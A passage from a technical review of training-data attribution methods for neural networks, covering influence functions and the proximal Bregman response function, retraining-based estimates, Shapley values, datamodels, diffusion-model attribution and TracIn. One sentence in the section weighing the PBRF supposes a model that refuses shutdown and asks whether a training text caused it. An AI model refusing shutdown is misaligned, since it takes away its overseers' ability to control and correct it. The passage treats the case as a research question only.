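| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

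The drop from the smallest network to the largest is clear, but finer comparisons aren't reliable because each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images. That implies a standard error of about 0.16 when the true correlation is zero. Weight decay also doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks did better without it.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. The measurement was suspect, because when they trained the model for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68, which could easily exceed the effect of a single training image. They suggested removing groups of images instead.

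Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each configuration. They found no significant effect of width or depth on accuracy, and noted that the original study had reported no statistical tests. But they retrained only the top layer, which is again a convex problem, so their test was easier than one on the whole network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that accuracy fell sharply in larger networks.

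They attribute part of this to continued training. In a small MNIST network, the test loss jumped abruptly during the extra steps, which suggests that the model was leaving the minimum at which influence had been calculated. Starting from the trained weights makes the model more likely to stay near that minimum, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Removing groups

The effect of removing a group of training examples is easier to measure than the effect of removing one, but the influence formula was designed for small changes. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how accurate the formula remains for groups in logistic regression. On each of five data sets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the test hard, they chose many groups of similar examples, such as clusters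 or examples sharing a feature value, and groups with extreme influence scores.

The rank correlation between the summed influence scores and the results of retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted size of the effect was often badly wrong, and usually too small. On a language task with natural groups, each made up of the examples one crowdworker had written, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86.

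Koh and colleagues traced most of the error to the removed group's contribution to the curvature, which the influence estimate doesn't subtract. Accounting for it is the group version of the leverage correction. For *k* identical copies of an example with leverage *h*, a Newton step gives the influence estimate divided by 1 − *kh*. This yields the correct change of 0.89 for the duplicated point (4, 4) in the regression example. They also constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs, so the good rankings on real data aren't mathematically guaranteed. They left neural networks as an open question.

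*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) improves the approximation by adding the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for interactions between members of a group. In logistic regression on MNIST, this raised the correlation with retraining results by at least 15% for groups of similar images. For random groups, the gain was small when the groups were small, but almost always exceeded 40% when they contained more than 36% of the data.

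In a network with two hidden layers, adding the second-order term made little difference. With or without it, the influence formula underestimated the effects, and its estimates did not correlate significantly with the retraining results. If the linear approximation had been the main problem, the second-order term should have helped more, which suggests some other mismatch between the formula and actual retraining.

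### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the mismatch down by moving from full retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time:

- **Warm start.** Training begins from the finished model's weights instead of the original random ones.
- **Proximity.** Damping in the influence formula has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current weights, so they add that penalty to the training objective.
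- **Non-convergence.** The objective changes so that the current weights are its minimum, even if the original training stopped early.
- **Linearisation.** Straight-line and quadratic approximations replace the network and its loss.
- **Solver.** LiSSA's approximate answer replaces the exact solution of the linearised problem.

Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by gradient descent shows why non-convergence matters. Suppose someone stops at 3, before the estimate reaches the mean of 4. Continuing to convergence without the 10 moves the estimate to 2.5, a change of −0.5. Continuing with all five numbers would have moved it to 4, so deleting the 10 changes the final estimate by −1.5. The influence formula, evaluated at 3, gives (3 − 10)/5 = −1.4, which is close to the −1.5 effect of the deletion and far from the −0.5 change from continuing without the 10.

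The first three changes together lead to a new target, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let *θₛ* be the weights at which training stopped, and *yᵢ(θ)* the network's output on training example *i*. To reduce the weight of example *z* by *ε*, the PBRF takes the parameters *θ* that minimise

*(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θₛ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²*.

Full removal corresponds to *ε* = 1/*n*. The sum replaces the training loss. Each *Dᵢ* is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far an output *y* has moved from the current output *yₛ*:

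*Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)*,

where *Lᵢ* is the loss on example *i* as a function of the output. Subtracting the straight-line part removes the pull towards the correct label. If the label is 1, the current output is 0.7 and the loss is half the squared error, moving the output to 0.8 gives 0.02 − 0.045 + 0.03 = 0.005. This is half the square of the movement, and any other label would give the same value. For the usual classification loss, minimising the sum is equivalent to training the network on its own current predictions instead of the labels. It keeps the model from learning anything new about the rest of the data.

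The middle term, *−εL(z, θ)*, falls as the loss on *z* rises, so minimising the expression pushes the model to undo what it learned from *z*. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters near their current values. When *ε* is zero, the current weights minimise the whole expression, even if the original training had not converged.

In the example of the mean, the PBRF without damping gives a change of −1.75. A damping of 1, equal to the curvature in this problem, shrinks that change to −0.78 and the influence estimate from −1.4 to −0.7. Damping therefore changes the quantity that the formula estimates, in addition to being numerically convenient.

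The new objective also justifies a common substitution. A network's Hessian has two parts: one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and one from the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. The Gauss–Newton Hessian keeps only the part from the loss,

*G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ*,

where *Jᵢ* contains the derivatives of the outputs on example *i* with respect to the parameters, and *Hᵢ* is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. *G* never has negative curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs, as it is for squared error and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Adding damping therefore guarantees an inverse.

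The Gauss–Newton formula drops part of the Hessian, which is an approximation in ordinary retraining. In the PBRF, that part is zero at the network's current weights because each Bregman divergence has a slope of zero there. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. The remaining error comes from extrapolating linearly from a tiny change in a training example's weight to its full deletion, plus any error in the solver.

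### The measured gaps

For each of a range of models, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and carried out every step of the decomposition. They measured the size of each step as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. Some of their results follow, but the scales differ between models, so only values in the same row can be compared.

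| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical data sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder (reconstructs its input), MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
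| Two-layer transformer language model, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

In the networks, nearly all the disagreement comes from the three changes that define the PBRF. For the language model, linearisation and solver error make up about 5% of the total. The second-order term did little for networks because it corrects an error that was already small.

Small distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because deleting one example while holding the model near its current weights and outputs may hardly change it. An estimate of no change would then also be close to the PBRF. Bae and colleagues ran a better check, testing whether influence scores predict which deletions matter more. They compared estimated and measured changes in test loss on a tenth of MNIST, and the table shows the rank correlations.

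| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence functions predicted the PBRF, though less well for LeNet than for the other networks, and their estimates had essentially no correlation with the results of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in four fully connected networks when they used the full Hessian instead of the Gauss–Newton Hessian.

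Bae and colleagues differ from Basu and colleagues on two points. They found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five components. They also found a large gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained weights, whereas Basu and colleagues had reported similar results from the two. Bae and colleagues suggest that earlier studies had reduced the gaps by using strong regularisation or training to convergence. In their own experiments, increasing weight decay shrank every component.

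### Rescue or concession

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed, and aren't necessarily fragile. Many later researchers have accepted this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adopts the PBRF for networks that process graphs, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) treats the summed influence of a group as an approximation to the group's PBRF.

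A precise target lets researchers tell whether a poor result comes from the solver, the damping or the question being asked. It is also much easier to measure than the effect of full retraining. For a model that stopped training early, removing the effect of extra training is an improvement, because people who ask about a training example don't want to know what more training in general would have done.

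Another experiment supports this last point without using the PBRF. Bae and colleagues continued training four fully connected networks twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the two results. Its rank correlation with influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 when only the run without the example was used. Both runs involved real training on real labels, so influence functions can predict more than the effects of a specially constructed objective. Wei and colleagues later adopted essentially the same comparison as their reference measurement for finished models.

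But the PBRF still measures how a finished model responds to further training. Someone who asks whether a model would have refused shutdown without a certain text is asking about a different training history, and Sindlinger and colleagues still define the target as removing the example and retraining from scratch. For that purpose, the PBRF is a compromise. Agreement with it shows that the linear approximation and the solver work, but not that the PBRF resembles retraining, which it mostly didn't in these experiments.

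Memorised examples show the difference. If a network fits an example with zero loss, the example's gradient is zero and the PBRF leaves the model unchanged, whereas a network that had never seen the example might get it completely wrong. The same problem occurs in linear regression, where the influence estimate is zero for an example with a leverage of 1. It is a particular problem for language models, since a common reason to trace an output is to find out whether the model memorised it.

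Bae and colleagues reply that the usual applications don't depend on exact retraining. To show this, they gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in a small MNIST experiment and ranked the images by their estimated effect on their own loss. Inspecting the top 20% by PBRF score found over 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions were also effective. Their only baseline was inspecting images in random order. A fairer baseline would be to inspect the images with the highest training loss, which requires no curvature calculation. Koh and Liang had made that comparison on a spam filter and influence functions did better, but the filter was a logistic regression model, not a neural network.

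Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, suggest a limit that fits both sets of results. They argue that most of the formula's problematic assumptions can be addressed, but not the assumption that two training runs stay close after a small change in the data. Influence estimates therefore become less predictive as training goes on, even with all randomness removed, which they illustrate on an image classifier and a language model. The estimates remain useful over short stretches of training, and a few further steps on influential examples were enough to correct wrong predictions.

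The near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch don't establish how much accuracy influence functions lose, because noise could have hidden real agreement. Bae and colleagues retrained only once per deletion and chose their 20 examples at random, whereas Koh and Liang chose the most influential ones.

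## Evidence from training many models: empirical influence, datamodels and Shapley values

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to train models with and without it and compare them. This does not require computing a Hessian or making assumptions about where training ends. But results vary randomly between training runs, so retraining methods average over thousands or even millions of models.

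### Empirical influence

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated how much each training image affects a classifier's accuracy on each test image. They trained many models, each on a different random 70% of the data, because removing one image at a time from a set of 50,000 would have taken millions of training runs, even for rough estimates. The empirical influence of training image A on test image B is the share of models trained with A that classify B correctly, minus the same share among models trained without A.

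Because the rest of the data varies at random, its effects average out, and the same models can be used for every pair of training and test images. The number of models needed for a given precision therefore doesn't depend on the size of the data set. The subset size of 70% was a compromise, because larger subsets better approximate the effect of removing an image from the full data set but leave fewer models trained without that image.

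Suppose ten models each train on a random half of the data, and five of them see a certain photograph of a bobsled. Four of those five recognise a bobsled in a test photograph, compared with two of the other five. The estimated influence is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/5 + 0.4 × 0.6/5) ≈ 0.28,

so the true effect could easily be zero. For *t* models split evenly, with accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1/√*t*, which means that halving it takes four times as many models.

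| Models trained | Standard error | Effect equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

A search over many pairs needs a stricter threshold than two standard errors. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 5 million same-class pairs of training and test images, and chance alone would put over 200,000 of them past that threshold. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, and counted only influences of at least 0.15. When they ran the CIFAR-100 search twice, with 2,000 models each time, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list was also in the other. The standard error with 2,000 models is about 0.02, so a pair with an influence near 0.15 can be counted in one search and missed in the other.

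They defined memorisation as a training image's influence on itself, which is how much more often models label it correctly when they are trained on it than when they aren't. Typical images score near 0, because models label them correctly without training on them, and odd or mislabelled images score near 1. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images, so memorising them helped the models classify new images.

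Strong influence on other images was much rarer. In ImageNet, 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set) depended heavily on at least one memorised training image, and 1,298 of them on exactly one. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. Retraining on CIFAR-100 without all the highly influential training images confirmed their effect. Accuracy on the test images they influenced fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy.

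Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This found 38 training images with a memorisation score above 0.25, whereas full retraining found 18,099. Most memorisation evidently happens in the earlier layers, which the shortcut did not retrain. Influence-function tests that retrain only the top layer, such as Epifano and colleagues' Iris experiment, therefore miss most of what a network memorises.

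### Shapley values

In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) instead aimed to divide the credit for a model's overall performance fairly among its sources of data. The leave-one-out effect is a poor way to do this. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.5 without either of two identical examples and 0.9 with one or both of them. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero, although together they raise accuracy by 0.4.

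The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, solves this by averaging over every order in which the examples could arrive. Whichever duplicate comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.2. For *n* examples, with *V(S)* as the performance of a model trained on the set *S*, the value of example *i* is

*φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)*,

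where the sum runs over all subsets *S* of the other examples and *C(n − 1, |S|)* is the number of subsets of the same size. This is the only rule that shares out the whole gain, values interchangeable examples equally, gives nothing to an example that never matters, and adds up correctly when performance is a sum of separate measures.

*Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) reports that Data Shapley had worked better than leave-one-out and influence-based scores for valuing data, though it could require a lot of computation. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes it as becoming a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare. This success is in valuing data for overall performance, so it is weak evidence about which method would best trace a particular output to its training data.

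The same averaging can be applied to a single query. Feldman and Zhang describe their estimate, when each subset is half the data, as closely related to the Shapley value. It is closer to the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, because the Banzhaf value gives every subset equal weight and nearly all subsets of a large data set contain about half of it. The Shapley value instead gives every subset size equal weight.

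### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated training itself as a function to learn from examples. The input is a list of which training images a subset contains, and the output is a trained model's result on one test image. Their datamodel is a linear approximation of this function:

*g(S) = θ₀ + (sum of θᵢ over the images i in S)*.

They trained models on *m* random subsets *S₁, …, Sₘ*, recorded the results *f(Sⱼ)*, and chose the coefficients that minimise

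*(1/m) Σⱼ (g(Sⱼ) − f(Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|*.

This is lasso regression, whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, on the assumption that most training images don't matter for a given test image. A datamodel fitted without the penalty to 300,000 trained models made worse predictions for new subsets than one fitted to 10,000 with a well-chosen penalty.

For *f*, they used the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. For over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the models were either always right or always wrong, so recording only whether the model was right would have left nothing to fit.

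Ilyas et al. trained nearly four million models for their datamodels paper, using CIFAR-10 and Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite photographs. This was feasible because the networks were small. Training one on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on one graphics processor.

| Share of data in each subset | Models, CIFAR-10 | Models, satellite photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | – |
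| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

To test the predictions, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of CIFAR-10 and averaged the margins of 100 models trained on each half. The correlation between predicted and measured margins was above 0.99. This correlation pools all the test images, so it partly reflects differences in difficulty between images, which a predictor could learn without any information about individual training images. The relationship was also linear for each of the three randomly chosen test images they plotted separately.

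A harder test was to predict the change in margin after removing groups of 10 to 1,280 training images. The groups were selected using the datamodel's coefficients, influence functions, TracIn (a gradient-similarity method) or the similarity of the network's internal representations. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite photographs, even though the datamodels had been fitted only to random subsets.

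For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues then looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make models misclassify it. For about half of them, removing 200 to 250 of the 50,000 training images was enough (the paper gives both figures). For a fifth, it took fewer than 40, whereas the best of the other methods needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the test images with groups chosen by datamodels, compared with 60% for the other methods.

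The largest datamodel coefficients usually belonged to training images that looked like the test image. Crowd workers reviewed the ten training images with the largest coefficients for each CIFAR-10 test image. For about 10% of the test images, a majority of workers judged that at least one of the ten came from the same scene. The training images ranked highest by influence functions often didn't resemble the test image. Resemblance is an imperfect test of influence, but datamodels also did better in the removal tests.

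These results describe the average model, so a datamodel can't explain why one particular run turned out differently from another on the same data.

### What the coefficients measure

Ilyas and colleagues had little explanation for why a linear function should predict the result of training a neural network. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) offered one in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. Harmonic analysis splits a function of many yes-or-no inputs into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on. Here each input records whether a training example is in the subset, and the output is the result of training, averaged over random seeds. Each example is included independently with probability *p*.

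Without a penalty, the best linear datamodel provably gives each example a coefficient equal to the average change in the model's output from adding that example to a random subset of the others. The remaining mean squared error equals the total size of the interaction terms for pairs and larger groups of examples. A lasso penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero.

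Suppose that a test image has a margin of 0 when neither of two near-duplicates is in the training data, 4 when one is, and 5 when both are. Each near-duplicate then adds 4 to the margin if the other is absent and 1 if the other is present. Its coefficient is therefore 2.5 if *p* is 0.5 and 1.3 if *p* is 0.9.

| Removed from the full data | True drop in margin | Datamodel, *p* = 0.5 | Datamodel, *p* = 0.9 |
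|---|---|---|---|
| One duplicate | 1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Both duplicates | 5 | 5 | 2.6 |

As *p* approaches 1, the coefficient approaches the leave-one-out effect, which influence functions were designed to estimate. With smaller subsets, whole groups of examples are often missing, so the datamodel predicts the effect of removing a group better and the effect of removing a single example worse. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated regression, where small subsets were best for detecting the effects of common features and large subsets for rare ones.

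A linear datamodel works well when interactions between examples are small. Saunshi and colleagues argue that these interactions should be small because two training sets with many examples in common tend to produce models that behave alike. They prove that the more similar these models' outputs are, the smaller the interaction terms must be. This gave them a way to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting it, using a number of trained models that doesn't grow with the size of the data set.

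For almost half of 1,000 test images, they estimated this error at less than 10% of the average squared margin. That standard is lenient because a datamodel can meet it with its constant term alone. If a margin averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 1, a datamodel that always predicts 10 has an error just under 1% of the average square, even though it explains none of the variation. This may partly explain why the fit looked best for images that models got confidently right or confidently wrong.

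Linearity can also fail badly. Suppose a model recognises a test image only if it has trained on more than half of a group of related images. If each subset contains most of the data, removing one image from the group almost never changes whether the model recognises the test image, but removing most of the group always does. Saunshi and colleagues show that the effect of removing a fixed share of the group can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. Using the margin can avoid this failure, because the margin keeps rising after the probability of the correct label levels off near 1. In a smoothed version of their example, a closely related margin is exactly linear.

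Datamodels therefore have their own theory, although they don't use the classical derivation of influence functions. The theory involves no gradients or curvature, and would apply to any procedure that turns a set of examples into a number. It gives a precise meaning to datamodel coefficients by relating them to the true effects of adding and removing examples. It doesn't prove that the inverse-Hessian formula estimates those effects well, and Saunshi and colleagues rely on Koh and Liang's experiments for that.

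### Noise across retrained models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of influence functions in leave-one-out tests to noise between seeds rather than to the influence formula. If removing an example shifts the average output by a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds, the shift reaches two standard errors only after about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. A shift of a hundredth requires about 80,000 of each. In their illustration, common attribution methods approximated the distribution of leave-one-out results well.

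The linear datamodeling score tests only effects on the average output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure an example's effect on the whole distribution of outputs, using quantities such as the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs in one distribution must move to match the other.

Their method doesn't require retraining for each removal. They train several models on the full data, estimate how removing an example would change each one, and compare the original outputs with the adjusted ones. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose training images whose removal would make the outputs vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the reduction. Datamodels fitted to average outputs, the standard empirical method, can't predict such a reduction.

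Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions without assuming convexity. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. They prove that, for runs that settle at a local minimum, the result approaches the influence formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof's conditions include shrinking step sizes and sufficiently fast convergence. On a small task of predicting the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

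### Attribution decay in image generators

All these methods assume that individual examples have effects worth measuring. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Dai and Gifford tested this assumption on diffusion models, which produce images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

To avoid retraining for each removal, they built ensembles of separately trained diffusion models and averaged the models' predictions at each step. They assigned each training image to a different combination of models, with the same number of models in every combination. To remove an image, they dropped all the models that had trained on it.

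Four models with two per image, for example, give six combinations. If models 1 and 2 trained on image A, deleting A means dropping them and keeping models 3 and 4. Every other image has a different pair, so at least one of the remaining models trained on it, and only A's influence disappears completely. Twenty models with ten per image give 184,756 combinations, more than enough for each of the 162,770 images in the study's largest training set to have its own. MIT's press article about the work, *When AI art has no author*, quotes a description of this as the first exact method for deleting data efficiently on a large scale.

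Dai and Gifford generated an image, then regenerated it from the same starting noise with each unit of training data removed in turn. A unit was a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. They call the largest resulting change the counterfactual radius and used it to measure how attributable the generated image was.

Across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew. The decline roughly followed a power law, which accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles when change was measured in pixels and 59% when an image-recognition model was used to measure change in meaning. The decline appeared for individual images, people and artists.

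Dai and Gifford tested whether the radius falls only because a single image is a smaller share of a larger training set. They divided MNIST into 96 units, so that each removal took out the same share of the data whatever the size of the training set. The radius still fell when they increased the training set from 256 to 8,192 images. They suggest that large data sets contain the same useful features many times over, so other images make up for the loss of any one unit. They expect the same in other kinds of model, but didn't test any.

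The removal is exact for the ensemble, but an ensemble isn't an ordinary diffusion model. Dropping some of its members also changes the output for reasons unrelated to the removed image, and this effect may shrink as the members are trained on more data and their outputs become more similar. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the experiment with 1,282 ordinary models, retrained from scratch with one MNIST image missing at a time. The radius again fell when the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images. This supports the main result, but only for small training sets of simple images.

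They conclude that tracing an output to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible in current commercial image generators. That is an extrapolation, since those models train on up to about a billion images. In their own test, only 14 of 3,731 generated black-and-white digits were completely unattributable, meaning that they stayed exactly the same whichever training image was removed. Some outputs of very large models also remain traceable, because such models produce near-copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million.

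If removing any single example hardly changes an output, an accurate leave-one-out method should score every example close to zero. Influence functions, datamodels and similarity searches would still rank the examples, and the top one could look like a convincing source. Dai and Gifford showed this for similarity by matching each generated image to its nearest training image, then removing the unit of training data containing that image. The larger the training set, the more often the regenerated image still matched the removed one, even though the removed image couldn't have been its source. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match for one output was an eighteenth-century landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the output largely unchanged.

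The results for classifiers are similar. Feldman and Zhang found that single training images strongly influenced only a small share of test images, mostly unusual ones, while Ilyas and colleagues could often change a prediction by removing a few hundred training images together. Attribution to groups may therefore work where attribution to single examples fails, but each group must include most of the examples that could substitute for one another. In Dai and Gifford's experiments, all of one artist's works were often too few.

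## Scoring training examples by gradient similarity: TracIn and its relatives

Gradient similarity estimates how much each training step on an example raised or lowered the model's loss on the query. It uses a single training run instead of the thousands that datamodels need. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, TracIn.

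### From one training step to a score

Suppose that each training step uses one example, and that the quantity being traced is the query's loss. TracIn starts from an exact score for each training example, which is the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used that example. These scores add up to the query's loss at the start of training minus its loss at the end.

Measuring these falls directly would mean choosing the query before training and computing its loss at every step. The following approximation avoids that:

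1. A step of gradient descent on example *z*, with learning rate *η*, changes the parameters by *−η∇L(z, θ)*.
2. A small change *Δθ* in the parameters changes the loss on the query *q* by about *∇L(q, θ) · Δθ*.
3. The step therefore lowers the query's loss by about *η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)*.
4. Summing over the steps *t* that used *z* gives

*TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)*.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a training example has gradient (1, 1) and a query has gradient (1, −0.5). With a learning rate of 0.01, a training step on the example lowers both parameters by 0.01. The change in the first parameter lowers the query's loss by 0.01 and the change in the second raises it by 0.005, so the loss falls by 0.005 overall. Dividing this fall by the learning rate gives a score of +0.5, so the example counts as helpful.

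The error in step 2 shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss at individual training steps of a small MNIST network, using 100 test images, and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the dot product approximates a step's immediate effect, but it doesn't test whether that effect lasts until the end of training.

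### Approximations and conveniences

Real training uses batches of examples. There is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the examples in a batch, but the approximation is easy to divide because the batch gradient is an average. Each of *b* examples gets 1/*b* of its own dot product.

Computing gradients at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version of TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints and treats each example as if the model had trained on it once per checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this may reduce accuracy, and the choice of checkpoints matters. On MNIST, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the final one, because gradients are tiny once the loss has levelled off. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. They also consider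 it an advantage that the checkpoint score doesn't depend on the order in which one particular run visited the examples.

Two other shortcuts make the gradients smaller. Random projection compresses them into shorter lists whose dot products are noisy but correct on average. Using only the last layer's gradients, as several of the original experiments did, ignores the example's effect on the earlier layers. Feldman and Zhang's attempt to measure memorisation by retraining only the last layer suggests that this omission can be large.

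Many later methods also normalise the gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), for example, treats raw gradients and gradients scaled to unit length as separate ways to represent a training example. The dot product of unit-length gradients is their cosine similarity, which is about 0.32 in the two-parameter example. Normalising stops examples with large gradients from dominating the ranking, but the derivation doesn't justify it. An example with gradient (2, 2) would have the same cosine similarity, although a step on it would lower the query's loss twice as much.

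Normalisation also gives every example a similarity of 1 to itself, so ranking examples by self-similarity, a common way of finding mislabelled data, no longer works. In *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for attribution methods, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) rate the plain dot product as better than chance at this task and cosine similarity as no better than chance.

### The original tests

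Garima and colleagues evaluated TracIn mainly by using it to find mislabelled examples. They changed the labels of 10% of the training images to the incorrect label that a trained model scored highest, trained a new model, and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. On CIFAR-10, the top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. The top 20% contained less than half of them when the ranking came from influence functions or from representer points, a method that expresses a prediction as a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. TracIn also performed best on MNIST.

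These results don't show that TracIn predicts the effects of removing data. With a single checkpoint, an example's TracIn score for itself is the squared length of its gradient, which tends to be large when the model fits the example badly. The comparison didn't include a simple ranking by training loss, and neither did Bae and colleagues' test on mislabelled images.

The test probably also put influence functions at a disadvantage. By the end of training, the CIFAR-10 network had fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, so most gradients in the finished model would have been close to zero. Influence functions use only those gradients, whereas TracIn also uses gradients from before the model had memorised the wrong labels. This is a real advantage for tracing memorised examples, which influence functions can miss.

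### How later training changes the effect of a step

Predicting how the finished model would differ without an example requires knowing what later training did to the effect of each step. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) had already worked this out in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the plain form of training in the derivation above.) They compared the actual run with an imaginary one that has the same starting parameters and the same batches, but skips the example. Each later step multiplies the difference between the two runs by about *I − ηH*, where *H* is the Hessian for that step's batch. If the model used the example at step *t* and training ended at step *T*, skipping it would raise the query's final loss by about

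*ηₜ ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₜ)*.

TracIn leaves out the product in the middle, and takes the query's gradient at step *t* instead of at the end.

Suppose the curvature in the two-parameter example is 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, each later step removes 10% of the change in the first parameter but only 0.1% of the change in the second. After seven more steps, less than half of the helpful change in the first parameter is left, and the harmful change in the second outweighs it.

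Most training runs use an example repeatedly, so these effects accumulate. In their 2024 paper on unrolled differentiation, Bae and colleagues derive the total on the assumption that gradients and curvature stay roughly constant. In a direction with curvature *σ*, they multiply the training gradient by

*(1 − exp(−σt)) / σ*,

where the training time *t* is the learning rate times the number of steps. When *σt* is small, the factor is close to *t* in every direction, and the score is proportional to the plain dot product. When *σt* is large, the factor is close to 1/*σ*, which gives the influence formula. For the example, that limit is 1/10 − 0.5/0.1 = −4.9, so influence functions count as harmful an example that gradient similarity counts as helpful.

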